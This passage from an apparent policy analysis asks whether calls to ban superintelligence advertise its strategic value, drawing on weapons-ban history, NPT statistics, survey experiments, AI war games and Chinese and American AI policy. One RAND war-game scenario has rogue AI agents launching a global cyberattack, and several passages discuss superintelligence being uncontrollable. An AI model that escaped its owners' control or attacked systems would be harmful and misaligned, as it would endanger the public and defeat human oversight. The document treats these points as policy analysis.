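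Poor military value explains part of this. The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons of this kind, by some estimates, without fully fielding one. Human Rights Watch interviewed people in the programmes and concluded that the weapons had very limited military use, partly because they were large, heavy, expensive and unreliable. It had a reason to think so, since it was campaigning for a ban. But *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that a senior Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, also said blinding was something "for which there were no ascertainable military requirements".

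The timing counts against this explanation. The Army had ordered fifty of the lasers despite years of disappointing results, and they performed no worse in October than in August. The politics had changed, however. Human Rights Watch had described ten American programmes in May, many of them publicly for the first time, and 51 members of Congress had written to Perry in July. Some officers also disliked the weapons. When the Pentagon sent three experimental lasers to Somalia that January, the commander there refused to let his troops use them even to dazzle people.

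The protocol did not strictly require the cancellation either. It bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their production, and it exempts lasers aimed at optical equipment, which is how Army lawyers had already classed the Laser Countermeasure System. According to his spokesman, Perry cancelled the system because he wanted the United States to take the lead. The campaign seems to have made blinding lasers embarrassing, and their low value made it easy for the Pentagon to give in.

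The effect on China is less certain. Doswald-Beck, who took part in the negotiations for the Red Cross, reported only "indications" that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market. The Washington Free Beacon later quoted the Chinese military's official newspaper as saying that China had been updating its blinding lasers "in recent years". American interest did not disappear either. Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006) cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that the treaty had not stopped the US military from developing such weapons.

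The early history of blinding lasers is also a small test of whether calls for a ban advertise a futuristic weapon. Sweden first proposed banning them in 1973. When it tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986, a few interested states objected, and most of the others had not heard of the weapons and took them for science fiction. Sweden raised the subject at the United Nations that year and the next, and got the same indifferent response. Arkin links the later burst of American laser projects to the 1991 Gulf War and a new enthusiasm for "nonlethal" weapons, and does not connect it to the Swedish proposals.

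Doswald-Beck found that many ministries were indifferent to the ban until they heard about actual Chinese and American blinding lasers, and then supported it. Governments that learned of the weapon in 1995 could have ordered some, but most seem to have thought first about the danger to their own soldiers' eyes. They were able to put that first because nobody expected a blinding laser to decide a war.

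This limits how far the case applies to other technologies. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons before anyone uses them. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replies that the two kinds of weapon differ in crucial ways. One difference is surely that armies expect much more from autonomy than they did from blinding people, and they would expect even more from superintelligence.

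### Anti-personnel mines

Armies used anti-personnel mines for most of the twentieth century, so governments already knew about them when they signed the treaty banning them in Ottawa in December 1997. The treaty forbids using, making, stockpiling and transferring the mines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

Campaigners against anti-personnel mines relied mainly on pictures of maimed civilians, but they also argued that the mines had little military use. In a 1996 study of 26 conflicts, the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that the mines had rarely made a decisive difference. In April of that year, fifteen retired American generals and admirals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

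Production and trade of anti-personnel mines also fell among countries that did not join the Mine Ban Treaty. More than 50 countries once made these mines. *Landmine Monitor*, the annual survey of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, now lists about a dozen that still do or have kept the right to. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, and has not made any since 1997. Several other countries that never joined, including Russia, China, India and Israel, declared limits on their exports. Openly acknowledged sales between governments almost stopped.

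States outside the treaty that stopped exporting mines did not necessarily value them less. Once most governments had promised not to buy mines, producers had few customers left, so an export moratorium cost them almost nothing. Russia and India went on making mines for their own forces. The American decision is better evidence of a change in attitude, although the United States kept a stockpile and insisted for years that it needed mines in Korea.

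In 2025, five countries that border Russia announced that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in a joint statement in March, saying that the military threat to countries next to Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland followed in April. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities, and the withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

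These countries already feared Russia, but the war in Ukraine had added evidence about the military value of mines. Russian minefields, which mixed anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. In November 2024 Finland's chief of defence suggested reconsidering the ban because Russia was attacking with large numbers of infantry. The same month the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Governments could most easily accept the claim that mines had little military value when they did not expect to be invaded.

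Finland never fully accepted the Mine Ban Treaty. It joined only in 2012, after years of objections from people who wanted mines to defend its long eastern border, and it bought other weapons to replace them. When Finland left the treaty, its leaders promised to use mines responsibly. They still regarded the harm to civilians as serious, but they now thought the risk of invasion was worse.

Norway borders Russia but stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty. It had hosted the treaty's negotiations, and its government warned that leaving would weaken the stigma against the mines. A country that feels threatened can therefore still keep a ban, at least if it has made the ban part of its foreign policy. But most of the treaty's members on Russia's border gave it up within a few months.

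### Sweden's bomb

Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons is a closer parallel to superintelligence than the cases of biological weapons, blinding lasers and landmines. A rich army could do without those three, but nuclear weapons were widely agreed to be enormously powerful.

Swedish military scientists began studying the atomic bomb in 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Sweden to have nuclear weapons. The country had uranium, good engineers and a reactor programme that could have supplied plutonium. It was neutral, so no ally was formally committed to defending it against the Soviet Union. In a 1957 poll, slightly more Swedes favoured a bomb than opposed it.

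The governing Social Democrats were split over the bomb. The party's women's federation and the foreign minister, Östen Undén, opposed it. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, had leaned towards acquiring it but put off a decision. Parliament officially limited the work to research on protection against nuclear attack, but the scientists interpreted that limit generously. By the mid-1960s the government was saying that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest. It signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and the remaining weapons work ended in the early 1970s.

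In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), the political scientist Maria Rost Rublee argues that ideas about what nuclear weapons meant strongly influenced decisions like Sweden's. She distinguishes leaders who are persuaded that the weapons are a bad idea from leaders who still want them but give in to social pressure. She considers Sweden largely a case of persuasion. Opponents forced a long public debate in which many politicians and officers came to think that a small Swedish arsenal would make the country less safe by giving the Soviet Union a reason to strike it early in a war. Sweden also became active in disarmament talks, where having its own bomb would have been awkward.

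Other accounts put more weight on money and protection. A bomb would have competed with fighter aircraft for the defence budget, and parts of the military became less keen on it once they saw what they might lose. The historian Thomas Jonter, who studied the Swedish archives, describes repeated delays in the technical programme. The United States also offered cheap reactor fuel on condition that Sweden used it for peaceful purposes, which made an independent supply of plutonium harder to justify. Despite Sweden's official neutrality, its leaders had good reason to expect American help if the Soviet Union attacked.

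These explanations are fairly compatible. American protection and the cost of aircraft made it easier to believe that a bomb would do more harm than good. But cost and security alone do not easily explain why the debate turned so far against a bomb, since the Soviet Union did not become less dangerous between 1954 and 1966 and Sweden's ability to build one had improved. Rublee's account partly explains the shift, although it is hard to prove that officials believed the arguments they repeated.

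The Non-Proliferation Treaty had little effect on Sweden's decision, because Sweden had almost decided against building nuclear weapons before the treaty opened for signature. The years of talk about banning nuclear weapons did not lead Sweden to build them, and may have helped its leaders find a respectable reason to stop.

### Useless, shameful or replaceable

In these cases, interest fell when governments came to see a weapon as useless, shameful or replaceable. Several of these reasons were usually present at once, so the cases cannot show which mattered most. Four cases are also too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a pattern to test, and superintelligence fits that pattern poorly.

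Campaigners can hardly call superintelligence useless, because their case for banning it rests on its power. ControlAI's draft bill defines it by its capacity to defeat a country's armed forces. Nixon could also speak more credibly about germ weapons because his government had tested them for decades, whereas no government has tested a superintelligence. His decision closed the programme that Meselson thought was advertising the weapons. A call for a ban does not close any programme, so governments can go on learning whatever they now learn about superintelligence's value from AI companies' work.

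Shame is a more plausible way to lower interest in superintelligence. The religious leaders who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* could help to make building it seem reckless or arrogant. But campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines could point to a blinded soldier or a child who had lost a leg, and neither weapon had a peaceful use to weigh against those injuries, whereas people who want superintelligence can promise cures for diseases. Shame also weakens when states feel threatened, as the withdrawals from the mine treaty showed. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage would feel far more threatened than Finland did when it withdrew.

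Campaigners can also argue that superintelligence is replaceable. Narrower AI systems might provide much of the medicine, economic growth and military help that governments want, and the note above the Statement's text mentions the benefits of AI tools. This argument could persuade a government mainly interested in wealth, but it is weaker for defence. American nuclear weapons deterred a germ attack whether or not the Soviet Union kept its germ weapons, so Nixon did not have to be right about Soviet intentions. It is not clear that narrower AI would protect a country from a rival's superintelligence, and if it would not, it can replace superintelligence only as long as nobody else builds it.

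The remaining message is that no one can control superintelligence. If officials believe this, it can reduce their interest more than the other messages can. A government under threat may decide that a weapon it had thought useless is useful, or accept one it considers shameful, but it gains nothing from a system that would turn on it. In the earlier formula, the claim lowers perceived controllability but does not change the value of a controlled system. Sweden offers some support for this approach, because opponents of a Swedish bomb argued that owning one would endanger the country and did not have to deny that the bomb was powerful. They also had more than a decade to make the case, in a country that expected American help.

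Biological weapons are a less encouraging precedent. Nixon publicly called them potentially uncontrollable, and the Soviet Union went on to develop smallpox as a weapon, though it is much harder to control than anything in the American arsenal. Officials can also treat uncontrollability as an engineering problem. The United States spent years on field trials to make the behaviour of germ clouds more predictable, and by Tucker's account they largely succeeded. A ministry has no reason to fund more work on a weapon it is told is useless, but it may fund research on control if it hears that superintelligence would be decisive and nobody can control it yet.

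## Statistical studies, survey experiments and war games

Case histories show that a weapons programme can grow or shrink after a ban, but not how often each happens. Statistical studies can cover every state in every year, including years when nothing happened. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single message, although researchers have run most of the relevant ones on the general public, not officials. War games put people in officials' roles and record what they recommend.

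### Members and non-members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids nuclear weapons to all members except the five countries that had tested one before 1967. Nearly every state has joined. Two political scientists, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, collected 13 statistical studies of whether membership is linked to less proliferation. Six found that it is, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a critique published by the Washington think tank CSIS. If the treaty strongly attracted its own members to the bomb, some studies should have clearly linked membership to more proliferation.

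These studies are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to join the treaty. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has never wanted a nuclear weapon, so its membership is not evidence that the treaty restrains anyone. Another government may want the bomb but join under pressure from allies, or to get help with civilian reactors, and then be hindered by inspectors. A third may join sincerely, but its later leaders may regret joining and fear that expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. CSIS points out that researchers cannot distinguish these governments from the data, and that all three have reason to present themselves as harmless.

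Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country-year, such as Brazil in 1985, they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the NPT, partly from its record of joining other treaties, and used the estimate as a proxy for its underlying preferences. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it. The estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

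CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that the matching removes the problem. A government that secretly wants the bomb will try to resemble one that does not, so two countries that look alike in the data may have different intentions. Researchers also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few programmes that recoding one or two can change a result.

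Still, the hidden differences between members and non-members would have to be large to produce the published figures if the treaty had no effect. If governments that privately want the bomb pursued it in 10% of years and other governments never did, about 67% of the matched non-members would have to want it, compared with only 11% of the matched members. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks also suggested that only a large omitted factor could reverse their finding.

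In 2016, the political scientist Mark Bell put the variables from statistical studies of proliferation through three demanding tests. He changed which other factors the models included, checked the models' predictions on cases not used to fit them, and used a machine-learning method to look for complicated patterns. No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely agree with him and say that most experts already knew how limited the statistics were. They also warn that a weak correlation does not prove that a factor has no effect.

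### An effect that the comparison would miss

Even a perfect version of Fuhrmann and Lupu's study could miss an advertising effect, because non-members hear about a ban too. If the treaty had made nuclear weapons look more valuable to every state, members and non-members would both have wanted them more, but the treaty would have restrained only its members. The gap between the two groups would then have grown, making the treaty look more successful.

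For example, suppose that without any treaty, the matched countries would have pursued nuclear weapons in 3.9% of years. Suppose also that the treaty lowered this rate to 1.14% for countries that joined and, by advertising the bomb's value, raised it to 6.65% for those that stayed out. Those are the two rates Fuhrmann and Lupu found. But if half the countries joined, the overall rate would still be 3.9%, and the treaty would only have moved weapons programmes from members to non-members. There is no evidence that this happened, but comparing members with non-members cannot rule it out.

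Comparing the years before and after the treaty could detect an effect on all states, and Solingen and Malnight stress that studies need to separate the two periods. Fewer states seem to have begun nuclear weapons work in the three decades after 1970 than in the 25 years before, whereas a strong advertising effect should have increased the number. However, export controls tightened over the same period, and many of the states most likely to seek these weapons had American or Soviet protection, so the treaty may have contributed little to the decline.

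The NPT could also do little to advertise the value of nuclear weapons, because every government had known since Hiroshima that they worked, and five countries had them by 1968. Governments are much less certain about superintelligence, so the NPT findings are a poor guide to how undecided governments would respond to a call for a ban, and those are the governments it could influence most.

The treaty also came with inspections, help with civilian nuclear power and the threat of sanctions, so the 5.5-point gap measures the whole package. A petition or a private member's bill has none of these, so the gap gives no reason to expect that calling for a ban will by itself reduce interest in superintelligence. The statistics do suggest that a ban in force can go along with much less pursuit of a weapon that everyone knows to be decisive, which would be very hard to explain if forbidding a weapon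 always made it irresistible.

### How rivals change support for a weapon

In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many scientists signed a letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Surveys at the time suggested that most Americans opposed these weapons. But Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, suspected that people had answered without thinking about why a country might want them. He ran two survey experiments on the American public and found that support for developing the weapons rose significantly when the question mentioned that other countries or armed groups might develop them. People also became much more willing to use the weapons if that would protect American troops.

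These experiments support one part of the earlier model, in which a government becomes keener to build superintelligence when it thinks a rival will build it anyway. Because respondents were chosen at random to read about the rivals, prior differences between respondents cannot explain the result. The experiments varied the rivals' behaviour, not the ban letter, so they do not show that the letter made anyone keener. They would be direct evidence of an advertising effect only if hearing about a ban made people believe that rivals were building the weapon, which could happen if, for instance, officials suspected that the country asking for the ban intended to cheat.

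Charli Carpenter, who had run one of the earlier surveys in 2013, disputed Horowitz's conclusions on Duck of Minerva (2016), a blog about international politics. Her survey had found that a majority of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, including a majority of the military personnel who took part. She read his paper as an attempt to show that the public was less hostile than it had seemed. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), where he called her survey "path-breaking" and defended asking about specific situations.

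Carpenter and Horowitz were partly arguing about law. Campaigners had claimed that autonomous weapons offend the "public conscience", a phrase in the laws of war, and asking people a plain question may be the best way to test that claim. Horowitz's approach is more useful for predicting what states will do, because no defence ministry decides on a weapon without considering its rivals. But Carpenter also found that respondents who were unsure how they felt leaned towards precaution. Undecided governments should learn the most from a ban call, and if they resemble those respondents, some of them will become more careful, though a poll of individuals is slim evidence for that.

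Information about danger can move opinion the other way. *Algorithmic Aversion*, a 2023 survey experiment, examined three objections to autonomous weapons: that they cause accidents, that nobody can be held responsible for what they do, and that killing by machine is undignified. Attitudes depended heavily on whether respondents believed the weapons were more error-prone than systems with human operators, while the evidence that concern for dignity mattered was weaker. Believing that a weapon is error-prone is fairly close to believing that it is hard to control, so the result supports the view that campaigners can reduce interest in a powerful system by convincing people that it will not do what its owner wants. It also suggests that doubts about control may work better than moral disgust, at least when disgust competes with military need.

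A call to ban superintelligence may carry both messages. Experiments that vary rivals and reliability separately do not show which message has more influence on a reader who receives both. In the earlier worked example, the answer depended on how sure the government already was that its rival would build superintelligence.

### What warnings about AI do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a different complaint about warnings, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. In three online experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about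 catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, respondents were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that even a headline can convey a warning. This matters for the balance link in the earlier chain, because a call for a ban that frightened nobody could only advertise superintelligence's strategic value. But the experiments measured concern, and a person can become more worried about a technology and also more convinced that their own country needs it first. The headlines were also about risk in general rather than prohibition.

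The effect may not last. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns that warn of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They blame people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, the difficulty of grasping exponential growth and the lack of connection to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to act on AI risk, so they have an interest in finding messages that work.

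If they are right, campaigners might win over more voters with messages about jobs and mental health, but those messages would do little to deter states, except through the pressure those voters put on their governments. Because the messages do not mention military power, they should have almost no advertising effect on a defence ministry, but they also give it no reason to doubt that it could control a superintelligence.

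It is uncertain how much this evidence reveals about officials. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered 162 comparisons in which researchers had tried the same treatment on political elites and on the public, and reported in 2022 that scholars tend to exaggerate the differences between the two groups. That makes the surveys better evidence about officials than they first appear. But officials have classified information, colleagues who argue with them and budgets to defend, and a questionnaire reproduces none of these.

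### War games about an AI race

War games come closer to how governments decide, because players have to agree on a recommendation. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game run since about 2020, players act as the United States, China and the big AI companies, competing to build ever more powerful systems. The players have ranged from students to people working in government and technology. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games reported that AI races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often negotiated agreements, but these were hard to maintain, and a sudden crisis could change the direction of a game.

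All players of *Intelligence Rising* start in a race, so the game cannot show whether a warning would bring a new state into one. The main findings also come from the facilitators' recollections and judgement rather than a comparison of teams given different information. Still, the repeated agreements are some evidence that knowledge of a decisive prize does not always outweigh the fear of disaster, since players who knew that advanced AI would decide the game often tried to restrain one another.

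The research organisation RAND has run a larger series called Day After AGI. RAND's Girven describes 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, played by policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, which implies about 13 players per run. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players agree on advice for the president.

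*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for direct support. Either piece of news would persuade an official that AGI was valuable far more effectively than a petition would, because in each case someone with inside knowledge was betting heavily on it.

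Not all players responded by racing. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese progress or speed up American work. Players who put more weight on safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether getting to AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Many wanted the government to be able to check such technical claims for itself.

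This pattern closely follows the earlier formula for the value of building. Players often suggested capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data, some of it classified, which gives some idea of what extra effort might look like in practice. But the runs do not show that changing a player's mind about AI safety would have changed the recommendation, because players brought their existing beliefs with them. For example, someone who has spent a career on China policy may care less about safety and want to race for other reasons. With six runs and perhaps 80 players, there were also too few groups for reliable comparisons.

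In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, players acting as the president's senior security advisers respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) summarise four runs of it in a companion report also called *Infinite Potential*. The two scenarios differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show that visible danger leads to restraint while a rival's programme leads to racing. Neither scenario, as RAND summarises it, includes a call for a ban.

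### How to test a ban call on officials

None of the studies described here shows officials a call to ban superintelligence and then measures whether they become more or less interested in building it. An experiment that did this could settle, or at least narrow, much of the disagreement over whether such calls advertise superintelligence's strategic value. The participants should be people from several countries who advise on state programmes, such as defence planners, budget officials, intelligence analysts and officers at staff colleges. Each would read one of five short texts, chosen at random.

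| Text | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| An article about computing standards | Officials' views without any prompt |
| A neutral description of superintelligence | The effect of merely hearing about it |
| The same description, with campaigners' call for a ban | What the ban call adds |
| The same call, with a rival government's support | Whether it matters who is calling |
| The same description, with a call to slow AI development | Whether a ban advertises more than pacing does |

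The second text is the most important control. Without it, researchers could mistake an effect of mentioning superintelligence for an effect of proposing to ban it. Campaigners could avoid an effect of the proposed ban by demanding something else, but they could avoid an effect of mentioning superintelligence only by keeping quiet about it.

Before and after reading, officials would estimate how likely superintelligence is to be decisive, how likely their own country would be to control it, and how likely a rival is to build it regardless. They would then divide a fixed budget among ten technologies. A fixed budget is better than a question about support, because officials could say they support a programme without having to take money from something else to fund it. At the end they could request a detailed briefing on one of the ten. A rise in requests for the superintelligence briefing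 would be evidence of an attention hazard, even among officials whose estimates had not changed.

The numbers are manageable. In the earlier worked example, a ban call raised a government's estimate of decisiveness from 30% to 39%. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × 7.84 × σ² / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, σ is how widely individual answers vary (their standard deviation), and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 25 percentage points and δ is nine, each group needs about 121 officials. Adjusting for the answers they gave before reading could halve that, if the earlier and later answers are closely related.

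An average could hide the most feared result, in which a warning frightens most officials but tempts a few. Researchers would therefore also have to compare how many officials in each group put a large share of the budget into superintelligence. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people per group. Very few ministries would release that many, so the study would probably have to recruit from several countries or include retired officials.

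Governments also decide in groups, where one keen member may persuade the rest or lose the argument. Between 2018 and 2020, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a randomised war game about a nuclear crisis with 580 players, varying what teams knew about cyber weapons. RAND could randomise Two Moonshots by telling half the groups that China had proposed a ban instead of a $200 billion programme. With 580 players in teams of five, there would be 116 teams. That sample could only detect a difference of at least about 25 percentage points in the share of teams that choose to race, so it would probably miss a modest effect.

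Many officials, especially in Washington and London, have already heard of the campaign. For them, the experiment would measure the effect of one more call for a ban, which may be close to zero. Officials in countries where the proposals got little coverage would be better subjects, but campaigners might regret attracting their attention. Researchers could reduce that risk by using a fictional technology that is equally powerful and dangerous, though this would make the experiment less realistic.

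A cheaper test would use legislators. Groups such as ControlAI already brief members of parliament one by one. If a group randomly chose which members to brief first, researchers could compare them with the members still waiting over a few months, counting how often each set asked ministers for a ban and how often it asked whether Britain was falling behind. If the briefings mostly produced questions about falling behind, that would be an early sign that the campaign was advertising the strategic value of superintelligence.

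## Other causes of state interest in advanced AI

Outside an experiment, the closest thing to a control group is what governments said and funded before the *Statement on Superintelligence* appeared in October 2025. By then they had heard for years that AI would bring power and wealth, but much less about superintelligence.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about a decade sooner than experts had expected. In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links the plan directly to AlphaGo. It says China learned from AlphaGo's win that AI would be critical to economic and military superiority, and that China was behind.

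Much of the evidence that AlphaGo influenced China's AI plan comes from two professors who advised on the plan and spoke to the *New York Times*. Quartz reported at the time that they thought defeats at Go had contributed to the plan's ambitions. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that they called AlphaGo's success a "Sputnik moment" that made officials immediately reconsider their AI strategy.

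The dates are partly consistent with the match having prompted China's AI plan. *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), by the defence researcher Elsa Kania in The Diplomat, dates the formal approval to draft a plan to no later than July 2016, four months after the match. But the head of the search company Baidu had already proposed a state-funded "China Brain" programme in 2015 and welcomed military money for it. Chinese agencies also issued an earlier AI plan in May 2016, translated in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. That was only two months after the match, which is little time to write such a plan from scratch. When the government chose 15 scientific "megaprojects" that summer, it left AI off the list, adding it only in 2017.

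American plans probably contributed to China's interest in AI too. The Obama administration published several AI strategies in 2016, and Ding found evidence that Chinese officials used American strategy as a reference point for their own. In its 2017 plan, China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and noted that the major developed countries were treating it as a matter of national security (translated in Creemers, Webster and colleagues, *Full Translation*, 2017).

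AlphaGo therefore seems to have accelerated an effort that was already forming. It still advertised AI's strategic value more persuasively than a petition could, because anyone could watch the program win, and nothing about a board game suggested that the program's owner might lose control of it.

### Putin's remark

Six weeks after China published its plan, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" (Meyer 2017, *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). People often quote the line as proof that governments have long considered AI decisive.

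Putin made his remark that the leader in AI "will be the ruler" during a school lesson that more than a million children were expected to watch online. His opening remarks, reproduced in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), named space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science as promising fields, but not AI, which came up later. Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) reports that he also spoke of threats that were hard to predict and did not want any one country to have a monopoly.

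Russia adopted a national AI strategy only in October 2019, and it has spent far less on AI than the United States or China. Perhaps Putin believed what he told the students but lacked the money and chips to act on it, or perhaps he was just encouraging them to study computing. Either way, a leader's grand claims about a technology don't reliably predict how much the state will spend on it.

### Washington before the Statement

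The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members approved the report, eleven months before the Statement. The report defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI.

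The commissioners also proposed that Congress let the government fund the effort through multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of nearly everything else in the defence supply chain. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power.

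This is strong evidence that some official advisers wanted to race to something like superintelligence before anyone had organised a prominent campaign to ban it. They did have access to earlier warnings, since the 2023 pause letter had made headlines around the world, and to a popular June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted that AGI would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. But the commission could only recommend the programme, and Congress had not funded it by the time the Statement appeared.

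The president's own policy was less specific. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Its introduction states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Its measures include faster permits for data centres, support for open models, more AI in the armed forces and tighter enforcement of chip export controls. An administration could want all of these without believing that one superhuman system would decide the race.

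Two other parts of the plan affect what a later call for a ban could teach American officials. The administration wanted intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, so it was already watching for rivals. It also wanted to invest in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs", so it already knew that control was a problem, and it seems to have thought research could solve it.

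### What companies and investors said

AI companies made far bolder claims than governments did. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes a June 2025 prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published four months before the Statement, that humanity "is close to building digital superintelligence". It also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as expecting AGI to cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy. Chinese officials could hear similar claims from companies at home. In September 2025, Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

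Investors have also backed claims about AI's importance with money. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that cumulative investment in American data centres would reach $3 trillion by 2029, and a McKinsey forecast of more than $5 trillion by 2030. Spending on that scale should impress a finance ministry more than signatures on a call for prohibition, because investors lose money if they are wrong.

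Investment in data centres gives officials good evidence that AI will be worth a great deal, but much weaker evidence that superintelligence will decide wars, because a data centre can pay for itself by running AI that does office work, writes software and answers customers. Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, warns that AI companies and defence contractors profit from exaggeration, so officials may discount the boldest claims, which are about superintelligence.

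### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced computing.

The chip export controls are a useful comparison because they should have advertised AI's strategic value more strongly than a call for a ban would. The United States gave up sales by some of its most successful companies to keep the chips from a rival, so the controls were unlikely to be a bluff. It also intended to keep building advanced AI itself. In terms of the earlier model, Beijing could infer from the controls that AI was valuable and that the United States would build it anyway. The controls gave Beijing no reason to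 doubt that the technology could be kept under control.

China spent more on chips afterwards. Its main state fund for the industry, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), has raised money in three rounds.

| Year | Capital (billion yuan) | American restrictions shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 | None comparable |
| 2019 | 204 | Measures against the Chinese firms ZTE and Huawei |
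| 2024 | 344 | The October 2022 controls |

The second round of China's chip fund, in 2019, was 47% larger than the first. Had the third round grown at the same rate, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, which leaves roughly 44 billion yuan ($6 billion) unexplained by earlier growth. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from only two rounds, and the 2019 round may itself have been partly a reaction to American pressure. The fund also covers the whole chip industry, including chips for cars and washing machines, and excludes tax breaks and local subsidies. Still, most of the money in 2024 continued a policy that China had followed for a decade.

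Chinese planners had also identified the country's weakness in chips long before the controls. In the 2017 plan, the State Council listed high-end chips among the things China lacked. That October, according to The Diplomat, China's main economic planning agency announced new AI projects with a focus on chips, and in December the industry ministry set goals for neural-network chips. *Forum* (2026), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, notes that Chinese ambitions in high technology "stretch back decades".

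The controls could have caused their part of the increase without changing anyone's beliefs about AI. A country that can no longer buy an important component has to make it or do without, whatever it thinks the component is for. Before October 2022, Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's best chips and had little reason to settle for domestic ones. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reports that the plan, adopted in March 2026, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve technological self-reliance. That wording fits a government worried about its suppliers at least as well as one that has discovered the value of superintelligence. A call to ban superintelligence cuts off no supplies, so it would not have this effect.

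The signal from the controls is even harder to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after they took effect. When the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership, briefly mentioned AGI in April 2023, it could have been reacting to the controls or to ChatGPT.

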